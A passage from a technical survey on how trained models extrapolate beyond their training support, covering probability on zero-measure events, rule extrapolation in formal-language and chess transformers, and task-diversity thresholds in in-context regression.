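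Another theory, by Bruno de Finetti and Lester Dubins, gives a conditional probability for every non-empty event, even in infinite settings. Dubins proved that any ordinary probability function can be extended to provide these conditional probabilities. Easwaran points out that the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't show how to calculate the extension. The theory also drops countable additivity, the axiom that ruled out a symmetric distribution over the equator's rational longitudes. And it allows an event's overall probability to fall outside the range of its conditional probabilities across a partition. This would happen on the sphere if the conditional probability were 1/2 on every circle through the poles, since the overall probability is 0.707. Easwaran prefers Kolmogorov's theory for this reason, and argues that its dependence on a partition is a minor drawback because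 real applications come with one.

In the 1980s the economist Roger Myerson developed a similar idea for games, where players need beliefs after moves that should never happen. A conditional probability system on a finite set of outcomes gives a distribution $p(\cdot \mid B)$ for every non-empty event $B$, with all of its probability inside $B$. If $A$ lies inside $B$ and $B$ lies inside $C$, the distributions must satisfy

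$$p(A \mid C) = p(A \mid B)\; p(B \mid C).$$

Myerson proved that every such system is the limit of the conditional probabilities of a sequence of full-support distributions. Choosing a system therefore requires deciding how likely the impossible outcomes are relative to one another. A predictor does not need all of these comparisons. For example, the system must specify how likely heads-tails is compared with tails-heads, given that one of them occurred, but this does not affect the forecast after either history.

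Events of probability zero are also hard to compare. A dart hitting the exact centre of a target seems more likely than 0 equalling 1, but classical probability gives both events probability zero. Pruss (2025), in *The impossibility of generating comparative probabilities from primitive conditional probabilities*, argues that taking conditional probability as primitive does not yield a general account of such comparisons either.

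Hájek's examples are persuasive about their particular conditional probabilities, but those values come from logic, independence or symmetry. After heads then tails, logic implies only that those were the first two tosses. Independence fails in the training distribution because the first toss determines all the rest. Symmetry gives a forecast of 1/2 if swapping heads and tails and reversing the order of the first two tosses both leave the probabilities unchanged. But that is an assumption about coins the trainer never used, and an alternating coin violates it.

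## A language model trained on strings of a's and b's

With coins that always land heads or always land tails, any forecast after heads-tails was compatible with optimal training. Reizinger and colleagues put real networks in the same position. They trained small transformers on a formal language, which is simply a set of allowed strings. The allowed strings were ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. All of them obey two rules:

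1. The string contains as many a's as b's (the equal-count rule).
2. No a comes after a b (the order rule).

### Where the loss stops

The only training string that begins with ab is ab itself, so after ab every optimal model assigns probability 1 to the end marker and probability 0 to another a. The prompt abaa has an a there, which puts the history off-support from that point on. Because the test strings come from the same language, even a perfect test loss does not determine how the model completes the prompt.

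The three policies below behave identically on the training strings but complete other prompts differently.

| Policy | Completes aab as | Completes abaa as | Completes baa as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scarcer letter until the counts match | aabb | abaabb | baab |
| Match the latest run of a's with as many b's | aabb | abaabb | baabb |
| End the string if an a has followed a b | aabb | abaa | baa |

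No completion of abaa can satisfy the order rule, but the first two policies still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. Reizinger and colleagues call it *rule extrapolation* when a model follows one rule after the prompt has broken another. But a single success is weak evidence that a model compares the counts. The second policy succeeds on abaa only because the opening ab is already balanced, and it fails on baa.

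### Three sets of models with nearly the same loss

The training set contained all 128 strings of up to 256 letters. Reizinger and colleagues tested the transformers on every eight-letter prompt that cannot begin a training string. Only five of the 256 possible eight-letter strings can begin one (four or more a's, followed by b's in any remaining places), which leaves 251 off-support prompts. The transformers followed the equal-count rule in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds.

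The researchers then trained two more sets of models with an extra loss term. They generated additional strings that began with off-support prompts and scored the models only on the letters after the eighth. Each full string had equal numbers of a's and b's in the "oracle" version, and one a or one b too many in the "adversarial" version.

| Training | Loss on strings from the language | Completions with equal counts | Range across runs |
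|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% in every run |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

If the 128 strings are equally likely and the average includes the filler symbols that pad the shorter ones, the lowest possible loss is about 0.019 per symbol. All three sets of models were therefore close to optimal. Their losses rise as rule-keeping falls, but the gaps are similar in size to the variation between runs. The off-support completions cannot have caused the gaps directly, because this loss does not include them.

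Models with the same architecture can thus reach nearly the same loss whether they follow the equal-count rule never, sometimes or most of the time. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the ordinary models' 43.7% to inductive biases. This must be right by elimination, since the loss does not distinguish among the completions, but the experiment does not identify which bias is responsible because it does not compare architectures or optimisers. The spread across seeds suggests that random details of training, such as the starting weights, matter too. The adversarial models were trained on data that pushed them to break the rule, so they show that such models exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them, and none of the 20 ordinary runs came near zero.

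Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7% with zero, the score of an untrained network. However, a model that ended every string immediately would follow the rule on 69 of the 251 prompts, or 27.5%, because those prompts already contain four a's and four b's. The transformers did better than that but were far from following the rule consistently.

### A nearly optimal model that gets the examples wrong

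Reizinger and colleagues' second result is that in-context learning is $\varepsilon$-non-identifiable, meaning that a predictor can come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and still be unable to learn in context.

A hidden Markov model generates each training text, and an underlying concept sets the model's transition probabilities. A prompt $S_n$ contains $n$ examples of one concept, separated by delimiters, and a test input $x$ follows. If the concept is nationality, the examples might pair "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American". Under the assumptions of the earlier proof by Xie and colleagues (2022), a predictor that matches the training distribution $p$ ranks the correct answer $y^*$ first once the prompt has at least $n_0$ examples.

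Reizinger and colleagues prove that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $n_1 \geq n_0$ such that, for every $n \geq n_1$, some distribution $q_n$ satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_n) \leq \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_y\, q_n(y \mid S_n, x) \neq y^*.$$

They construct $q_n$ by editing $p$ in one place:

1. Copy $p$ for every text that does not have the layout of a prompt with $n$ examples.
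2. For texts with that layout, keep every forecast except the last one, which is the forecast of the answer.
3. In that last forecast, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the probabilities of the two likeliest answers. Change the first to $(a_1 + a_2 - \delta)/2$ and the second to $(a_1 + a_2 + \delta)/2$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.

The two probabilities still have the same sum, but the runner-up now comes first, so $q_n$ gives the wrong answer. On a text with this layout, the edit adds at most $\log(2/(1-\delta))$ to the log loss, or about 0.69 nats when $\delta$ is tiny. Such texts are rare, because a delimiter has to appear at $n$ regularly spaced positions. The assumptions keep the probability of a delimiter at any step below some constant $c < 1$, so the layout has probability at most $c^n$, and

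$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_n) \leq c^n \log\frac{2}{1-\delta}.$$

If $c$ is 1/2 and the prompt has ten examples, the excess loss is at most about 0.0007 nats. This is the $\varepsilon/p$ bound from the coin examples at work. (The limit on delimiters does not cover the concept used in the prompt itself. The proof can ignore that concept because it is a single point in a continuous range and therefore has probability zero.)

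The proof involves no network or training algorithm, so it cannot show how often training finds such a distribution. A network that behaved like $q_n$ would have to recognise the layout, work out the right answer and then rank another answer above it, and the loss does not reward this. Each $q_n$ fails at only one prompt length, but making the same edit at every length from $n_1$ upward also keeps the excess loss small, because the contributions from each length form a geometric series. The result rules out any proof that low loss alone guarantees in-context learning, but it gives no reason to expect that ordinary training will fail to produce in-context learning.

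### Equal outputs and different internals

Two networks can also compute the same outputs with different weights, which Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability. The difference affects their outputs only after further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who embedded a small transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. A larger network trained directly reached the same loss with different weights, and the two larger networks differed by 10% in accuracy after further training on a new task.

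Low loss also does not determine a network's internal representations, which a researcher might inspect to predict off-support behaviour. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that represent each input and each possible output as a vector and assign higher probability to outputs whose vectors point in a similar direction to the input's. They construct a second model from the first by shuffling the output vectors among the outputs and moving the input vectors to match. As the output vectors get longer, both models put nearly all their probability on the same output for each input, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. Yet no linear transformation turns one model's input vectors into the other's.

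*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear patterns in the representations hold either in every model with a given next-token distribution or in none. But the theorem requires the models to agree after every possible input string. Two optimal models of the a-and-b language need to agree only on prompts from the language, so the theorem does not apply to them.

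### Which networks keep which rules

A follow-up paper, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), tested five architectures on six languages. The architectures were the transformer, the LSTM, an extended LSTM (xLSTM), a purely linear model, and Mamba, which carries a running state through the sequence instead of using attention. Each language combines two rules, and the test prompts break one of them. The table gives the share of completions that follow the other rule. The last column is the score for choosing every symbol at random.

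| Training strings | Rule still possible to keep | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A b, then any mix with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 86.2% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 100% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| $n$ a's, then $n$ b's | Equal counts | 37.6% | 43.8% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 15.4% |
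| $n$ a's, $n$ b's, then $n$ c's | Equal counts | 6.8% | 11.6% | 9.9% | 18.7% | 0.3% |
| Nested parentheses and square brackets | Square brackets nest correctly | 54.3% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
| Paired parentheses and square brackets, nested or not | Every square bracket has a partner | 100% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 98.0% | 12.7% |

The transformer did best on equal counts and nested brackets, while the LSTM did best or tied for best on the two languages that require an even number of a's. On those two, the transformer also broke the even-number rule on most prompts from the language itself, so it had not learned the rule. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers are known to have difficulty with parity (whether a count is odd or even). The transformer's loss was still almost the same as the LSTM's, at 0.277 and 0.276 on the first language.

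In the earlier experiment, models with lower loss kept the rule more often. That pattern did not hold for the language of $n$ a's and $n$ b's, where the LSTM had a lower loss than the transformer (0.019 against 0.022) but kept the rule less often. The linear model scored 27.5% on this language because it ended every string immediately, and Mamba scored only slightly higher.

The percentages are generous because Mészáros and colleagues report each model's highest accuracy and count only completions that ended. The transformer's 65.7% is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier 43.7%. The ranking also depends on how the models generate text. In the table, the models always pick the most probable next symbol. When they instead sampled each symbol from their predicted probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

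In a pilot study with 14 participants, Mészáros and colleagues also gave people three example strings and asked them to finish new ones as they saw fit. For the language of $n$ a's and $n$ b's, participants made the counts equal only 41.5% of the time. This figure is rough because the sample is small, but it suggests that equal counts are not the obvious continuation for people either.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

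To explain why a network might prefer one completion to another, Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that favours simple explanations. They adapt Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that averages the forecasts of all computable predictors and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In their version, each predictor $p_i$ must specify a forecast after every history $h$, including impossible ones. After training data $D$, the ideal forecast of the next symbol $x$ is

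$$p_R(x \mid h, D) = \sum_i \alpha(p_i \mid D)\, p_i(x \mid h), \qquad \alpha(p_i \mid D) \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D),$$

where $K(p_i)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $p_i$. Predictors that agree on all strings in the language give the training data the same probability $p_i(D)$, however much data there is. Only program length then separates them, and a program ten bits longer gets 1,024 times less weight. The weights depend on the training data but not on the prompt, so an impossible prompt does not lead to 0/0.

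This settles the off-support forecasts by adding an assumption, as the later layers of a Popper function do. The ideal predictor is uncomputable, and program length depends on the programming language. To explain why the LSTM and the transformer prefer different rules, a measure of simplicity would have to differ by architecture. Mészáros and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who measure simplicity in a programming language modelled on the transformer's operations.

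The order in which a transformer learned the language's two rules gives some evidence of a simplicity bias. Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probabilities that the transformer gave to all eight-letter strings during training. It first raised the probability of strings that obey the order rule, which they argue is the simpler rule, and only later narrowed this down to strings that also have equal counts. The final completions also fit a simplicity bias, since on this language the LSTM, xLSTM, Mamba and transformer always kept the letters they added in order but restored equal counts much less often. Mamba, however, favoured strings in the right order even before training, so its preference did not come from learning.

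A simplicity bias can also lead a model to the wrong rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve subproblems separately with models that write out their reasoning in one continuous text. With enough data, the continuous-text models do as well as the others on familiar problems. They do worse on unfamiliar ones because they have more text in context, which can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one.

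A competing explanation is that networks treat a new input like the most similar training inputs. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task where this strategy must fail. Small transformers learned to predict a row of cells that update by the XOR rule, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Gray removed one combination of inputs from all direct supervision. Changing any single input reverses the output, so copying the nearest training cases gives the wrong answer. With three inputs, for example, 111 gives 1, while 011, 101 and 110 all give 0. A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing entry, and Gray's analysis of its internal circuit confirmed that it computed XOR exactly. Similarity therefore cannot explain everything that transformers do with missing cases, although this one result does not establish how often they find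 the exact rule.

### From grammar to chess

English questions provide a more natural version of the two-rule problem. A model must turn a statement into a question. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the ordinary test contains only sentences on which the rules agree, so models that follow either rule score about 100%. On sentences where the rules differ, models score about 0% if they move the first auxiliary and about 100% if they move the main clause's.

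*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) applies this test to 79 transformers that were all perfect on ambiguous sentences. They fell into two clusters, one for each rule. Transformers trained on a bracket language also split into two groups, one that gave almost no correct answers off the training distribution and one that gave many. The paper concludes that a model either follows a rule or does not, with little in between. The transformers of Reizinger and colleagues do not fit this pattern, because their scores ranged from 34% to 63%. One possible reason is that each of the two rules in the question task covers every new sentence, whereas a model trained on a's and b's can treat different kinds of broken prompt differently.

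Rule extrapolation also occurs in a much larger network. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to choose the move that the chess engine Stockfish considers best. From about 528 million positions, they removed roughly 2.5 million that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. These positions had probability zero in training.

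On ordinary positions, every move the network chose was legal. On positions with extra pieces, 97.2% were legal, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were. Move quality fell much further. The network matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3% of ordinary test positions, 30.5% of those with extra pieces and 2.0% of those with many knights. Some of the decline may reflect positions with several good moves, where differing from Stockfish isn't necessarily a mistake, but on the boards with many knights only 13.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten.

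The gap between playing legally and playing well also appeared in complete games. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, about 96% of the network's moves were legal, yet it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a Stockfish engine adapted for chess variants. This is probably because the movement rules carry over piece by piece. A third queen moves like the first two, and queens appeared in millions of the positions the network was trained on. A good plan depends on the whole board and the aim of the game, so training on ordinary chess helps much less with planning when the pieces or the aim change.

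## Regression transformers tested on tasks missing from their training list

In linear regression with noisy data, a task missing from the training list is like the missing coin with a 0.95 probability of heads. The noise gives every prompt positive probability density, so optimality still determines the answers on new tasks, and those answers are bad. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that transformers trained on a long enough list of tasks still answer well on new ones, which is possible only if they don't reach the training optimum.

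### Two slopes and one unlikely point

Suppose each task is a line through the origin, $y = wx + \text{noise}$. In training, the slope $w$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is normal with variance 0.25. A prompt contains one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, and the transformer must predict $y$ at another $x$. A slope of 3 would fit this example exactly, but no training task has that slope.

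Bayes' rule can only compare the two slopes it has. The point lies 2 above one line and 4 above the other, so the likelihoods are in the ratio

$$e^{-2^2/(2 \times 0.25)} : e^{-4^2/(2 \times 0.25)} = e^{-8} : e^{-32}.$$

The odds are about 26 billion to one in favour of slope 1. The posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, is below 1 by less than one part in ten billion.

Ridge regression starts from a different prior, in which slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its estimate is

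$$\hat w = \frac{xy}{x^2 + 0.25} = \frac{3}{1.25} = 2.4.$$

The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated slope after one example at $x = 1$. The third estimator uses the two-slope posterior when $y$ is from −2.5 to 2.5 and ridge otherwise.

| Estimator | Training slopes (±1) | New slope (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal for the two slopes | 0.069 | 4.0 |
| Ridge | 0.200 | 0.52 |
| Two-slope posterior, with ridge for extreme $y$ | 0.070 | 0.92 |

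An estimator can answer well on the new slope if it is nearly optimal in training, but not if it is exactly optimal. The third estimator falls less than 0.002 short of optimal in training because extreme values of $y$ are so rare there.

Without noise, $x = 1$ can only produce $y = 1$ or $y = -1$ in training. The prompt with $y = 3$ is then off-support, and any answer is optimal. As with the rare coins, a limit can pick out an answer, but different limits give different answers. If the noise variance shrinks to zero, the Bayes estimate approaches 1. If training is noise-free but includes some tasks with normally distributed slopes, the estimate is 3, however few there are.

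### The list and the distribution behind it

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression tasks. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight numbers, and $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance 0.25, where the entries of the input $x$ are standard normal. Before training, they drew a list of $M$ task vectors from the standard normal distribution. Each training prompt used one vector from the list and contained 16 examples with fresh inputs and noise. The transformer predicted each $y$ from the pairs before it. The test prompts used new task vectors from the same normal distribution.

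The optimal estimator for the list is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It weights each listed vector $w^{(i)}$ by how well it fits the $n$ examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-S_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2.$$

The optimal estimator for the whole normal distribution is ridge regression:

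$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs so far and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Both are posterior means, and they differ only in the prior.

With normal noise, any listed task can produce any set of $y$ values, so the test prompts were rare in training but still within the training support. The dMMSE formula is also continuous in the prompt. By the earlier argument about continuous policies, a continuous network that reaches the lowest possible training loss must agree with dMMSE on every prompt up to the training length, including prompts from new tasks.

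Even a long list leaves large gaps in eight dimensions. With 32,768 vectors, a typical new task lies roughly 0.9 from its nearest listed neighbour. Once dMMSE puts nearly all its weight on that neighbour, its squared prediction error, excluding noise, is about 0.8. Ridge's is below 1/3 after 15 examples.

### Where transformers leave the list

With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the larger of the two main transformers performed like dMMSE, nearly optimally on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved away from dMMSE towards ridge and did much better than dMMSE on new tasks.

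The standard run used 128 million prompts, which is two million per task for a list of 64 but only about 3,900 per task for a list of 32,768. To test whether too little training explained the transformer's similarity to ridge on long lists, Raventós and colleagues kept the lists fixed and trained on two and four times as many prompts. The extra training made the transformer less like ridge for lists of about $2^{10}$ to $2^{14}$ tasks, but more like ridge from $2^{15}$ tasks upward. They call the point between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, where the effect reverses, the task diversity threshold.

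A smaller transformer had its threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, even with four times as many training steps. Below the threshold, this model first approached ridge and then turned back towards dMMSE. It turned later for longer lists, after a number of steps roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$. Beyond $2^{10}$ tasks this pattern no longer held, and the model was still approaching ridge after two million steps. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence that the learning process itself changes at the threshold, though no finite run can rule out a much later turn.

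Imprecise memory does not explain the result either. A network that could not store thousands of vectors exactly might treat each one as a small cloud of nearby vectors. Raventós and colleagues built an estimator with such a prior and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it from $2^{13}$ tasks onward. They also drew the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The threshold was again between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and past it the transformers approached the optimum for the Laplace distribution. The transformers therefore recovered the distribution that generated the task list, rather than favoring ridge regression as such.

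The threshold grew slowly with dimension, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions to $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. These are far too few tasks to fill the space. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the transformer's distance from ridge on new tasks hardly depended on dimension, while dMMSE's distance from ridge increased with dimension.

### The cost in training loss

Past the threshold, the transformer's training loss stays above the dMMSE minimum. Raventós and colleagues plot this gap without giving its size, but the two formulas limit how large it can be. Before any examples, ridge estimates zero and dMMSE estimates the average of the list, which lowers expected squared error by only $8/M$, or 0.00024 for 32,768 tasks. The list becomes useful once the examples start to single out one of its vectors. At the last prediction, after 15 examples, ridge's expected squared error is at most 0.58. No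 estimator can get below the noise variance of 0.25, so the gap there is at most 0.33.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, calculated the losses of the dMMSE and ridge estimators in a similar set-up. They found that the gap between the losses narrows as the list grows but never closes for a finite list. Their transformers came close to the dMMSE loss on short lists and to the ridge loss on long ones.

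Changes that help a network fit its training data can therefore hurt it on new tasks. Deepening or widening the small transformer raised its threshold, so it needed a longer list before it stopped following dMMSE. Widening the larger transformer made no difference. Raventós and colleagues also increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. But stronger weight decay left the network further from ridge past the threshold, making its answers less accurate.

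### Simplicity against fit

Carroll and colleagues tried to explain why a network would learn ridge when dMMSE has the lower loss. They trained a two-layer transformer with noise of variance 0.125, so prompts from new tasks were again rare but still within the support of the training distribution. The transformer ended up close to dMMSE when trained on up to 128 tasks and close to ridge when trained on 362 or more. For lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards ridge's and then rose towards dMMSE's during training, a pattern they call *transient ridge*.

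Their explanation borrows from Bayesian statistics, this time applied to the network's weights. For a large number of samples $n$, the posterior prefers the solution with the lower value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's loss per sample and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster, so a simple solution can win early and a more accurate one later. Suppose, for illustration, that dMMSE has a loss 0.001 lower than ridge and a complexity 50 higher. The preference then switches at about 670,000 samples. If the loss advantage is only 0.0001, it switches at about 8 million.

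Carroll and colleagues estimated complexity from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. For the dMMSE-like transformers, the estimate increased with list length and passed the ridge level at about the length where transient ridge first appeared, which supports the account. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate stopped rising, which may mean that those transformers only partly implemented dMMSE. The theory also predicts that training should always replace ridge with dMMSE eventually, but past the threshold it did not. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open, suggesting limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

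Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into a formula that predicts a transformer's outputs. They describe the network as a blend of a memorising predictor, whose prior is the training list, and a generalising predictor, whose prior is the distribution behind the list. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log odds in favour of memorising are

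$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes of the code and data that the memorising and generalising predictors need. $K_M$ grows as the list of training tasks gets longer. A logistic function converts $\eta$ into the memorising predictor's share of the blend.

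Only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to transformer outputs. In regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in those outputs on average. It did about as well on a classification task and on an urn task, in which the network predicts the colour of the next ball and the generalising predictor is a version of Laplace's rule for more than two outcomes. The fitted $\beta$ was smaller for networks with wider internal layers. In the formula, a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty on complexity, and these networks did memorise more.

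The noise variance in the eight-dimensional regression task was about 0.03, so new-task prompts were rarer than in the earlier experiments but still within the training distribution's support. The same was true in the urn task, where every urn could produce any sequence of balls. The formula's accuracy on outputs was also measured on prompts that used listed tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave its extension to new-task prompts for later work.

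Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that, past the threshold, more training brings a transformer ever closer to ridge. With 256 or 512 tasks, their transformers moved closer to both ridge and dMMSE over 100,000 steps, but approached dMMSE faster. They call this a refutation and think memorisation would probably win in all their runs after enough training. The two papers' measurements do not conflict, because the distance to ridge was still shrinking in both. The disagreement is about training runs that nobody has carried out. Even the formula allows the time until memorisation wins to grow without limit as the two predictors' losses converge.

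Two papers from 2026 suggest that the threshold is real but do not settle the question. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, each task is a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on recent ones. Transformers trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them, and a straight-line extrapolation suggests that they would memorise none if trained on more than about 5,000. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* describes a simplified model whose training loss always falls, but whose test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

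### Tasks from part of a sphere

A new task in these experiments comes from the same distribution as the list, so it lies between or near listed tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Their tasks are vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form a sphere. They trained only on vectors within an angle $\phi$ of one fixed direction, a region called a spherical cap. Each training prompt used a new vector from the cap and contained 50 examples. At test time, the transformer had to complete the last example in the prompt. The test vectors covered the whole sphere, including some pointing almost exactly opposite the fixed direction.

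Without noise, transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

Only the noise-free tests outside the cap were off-support. Ten noise-free examples determine a ten-dimensional vector exactly, so if that vector lies outside the cap, no training task could have produced the prompt. The training loss doesn't constrain the model's answer to such a prompt, so the model's correct answers came from inductive bias.

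With noise, the same prompts are possible but extraordinarily rare. For a cap of 135° and a test vector at 175°, the nearest vector in the cap is 40° away, and a typical prompt from the test vector is about $10^{20}$ times less likely under that nearest vector. Training used about 7.4 million prompts, so almost certainly none looked like this. The training distribution does determine a Bayes-optimal estimate for these prompts, but the estimate is wrong. As the examples accumulate, it approaches the nearest vector in the cap, with a squared error of about 0.47 beyond the noise. The sampled loss, however, constrained the model's answers to these prompts hardly more than it did in the noise-free case.

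Goddard and colleagues say that their transformers outperform the Bayes-optimal estimator outside the cap because they failed to fit it. This is right when the data are noisy, but it doesn't follow without noise, because the Bayes-optimal prediction is then undefined for prompts that no task in the cap could produce. An estimator could match the Bayes-optimal prediction on every prompt from the cap and still solve the equations exactly for every other prompt.

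Ignoring the cap also adds only a tiny error near the transition. The table shows how much of the ten-dimensional sphere each cap leaves out, and how much knowing the cap lowers the squared error of the first prediction from 1.

| Cap angle $\phi$ | Share of the sphere left out | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 99.3% | 0.58 |
| 90° | 50% | 0.067 |
| 120° | 5.9% | 0.0014 |
| 135° | 0.75% | 0.00003 |

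By these figures, a wide cap covers nearly the whole sphere, so a special rule for it barely lowers the loss. That can't be the whole explanation for the transition, because Goddard and colleagues also found it at about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap leaves out 25% of the sphere and knowing the cap lowers the loss by 0.0625. The transition angle was also the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers, whereas depth had raised the small transformer's threshold in the experiments with lists.

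The number of training tasks still matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers on lists of 4 to 2,048 vectors drawn from spherical caps of different widths. With too few tasks, the transformers did badly on all new vectors, both inside and outside the cap. With more tasks from a narrow cap, they did well only on new vectors inside it. When the cap was wide and the list was long, they did well across the whole sphere. A wider cap could partly make up for a shorter list.

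### Training tasks that match the test

A cap either contains a vector or excludes it, but training can also include every direction and use some far more than others. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact error formula for this situation. The training tasks follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $C_{\text{train}}$, which records how much the task vectors vary in each direction, and the test tasks have covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. The model is a simplified form of attention whose answer is a linear function of a few sums over the prompt, mainly $\sum_i y_i x_i$. No setting of its weights can reproduce dMMSE, so the architecture alone prevents it from memorising the list in that way.

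Part of the error depends on how the training and test covariances align. Letey and colleagues use a simpler quantity as an analogy, the trace of $C_{\text{test}} C_{\text{train}}^{-1}$ divided by the dimension. If there are two directions, with training variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If all the test variance, 2 in total, lies in the first direction, the measure falls to about 0.56, and if it all lies in the second, it rises to 5. So a test that differs from training can be easier than one that matches it, provided its tasks stay in the directions in which the training tasks varied most.

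The full measure also accounts for the noise and for the limited numbers of examples and tasks. Across test distributions, it had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of an ordinary two-layer transformer, compared with 0.96 for the simple measure. Adding training tasks sometimes increased the error when the test relied on directions that were weak in training. With few training tasks, it could be better to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test used. The noise variance in these experiments was 0.01, so the test prompts were again rare under the training distribution but still within its support.

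The evidence is mixed on task directions that training never used. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a linear attention model trained on task vectors from several flat subspaces, such as the lines along two axes, can also handle their combinations, such as vectors along the diagonal, which had zero density in training. If the examples are noisy, though, prompts from these combinations can still occur in training. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to all the training ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes a similar split in the wider literature. Many papers report robust results for linear regression, while a recent one found that in-context learning on language data generally succeeded only within the training distribution.

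A designer can also make unusual tasks less rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare task distributions with light and heavy tails. For a single slope, a standard normal distribution and a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom both give every value positive density. But at a slope of 10, the normal density is below $10^{-22}$ and the t density is about 0.0003, so only the t-distribution would ever produce such a slope in training. Azizian and Hasan's theory predicts that heavier tails help a model identify the right task when the test distribution shifts, but make it generalise worse when training data are limited.

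## Arithmetic transformers given instructions never paired with the task

The prompts for the regression transformers specified the task only through examples. A prompt for a language model usually also contains an instruction, which can be unfamiliar even when the task is not. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) ask when demonstrations, the examples in the prompt, can make up for an unfamiliar instruction. The answer depends partly on what a network does off-support, so they also examine how far the network's smoothness determines its behavior there.

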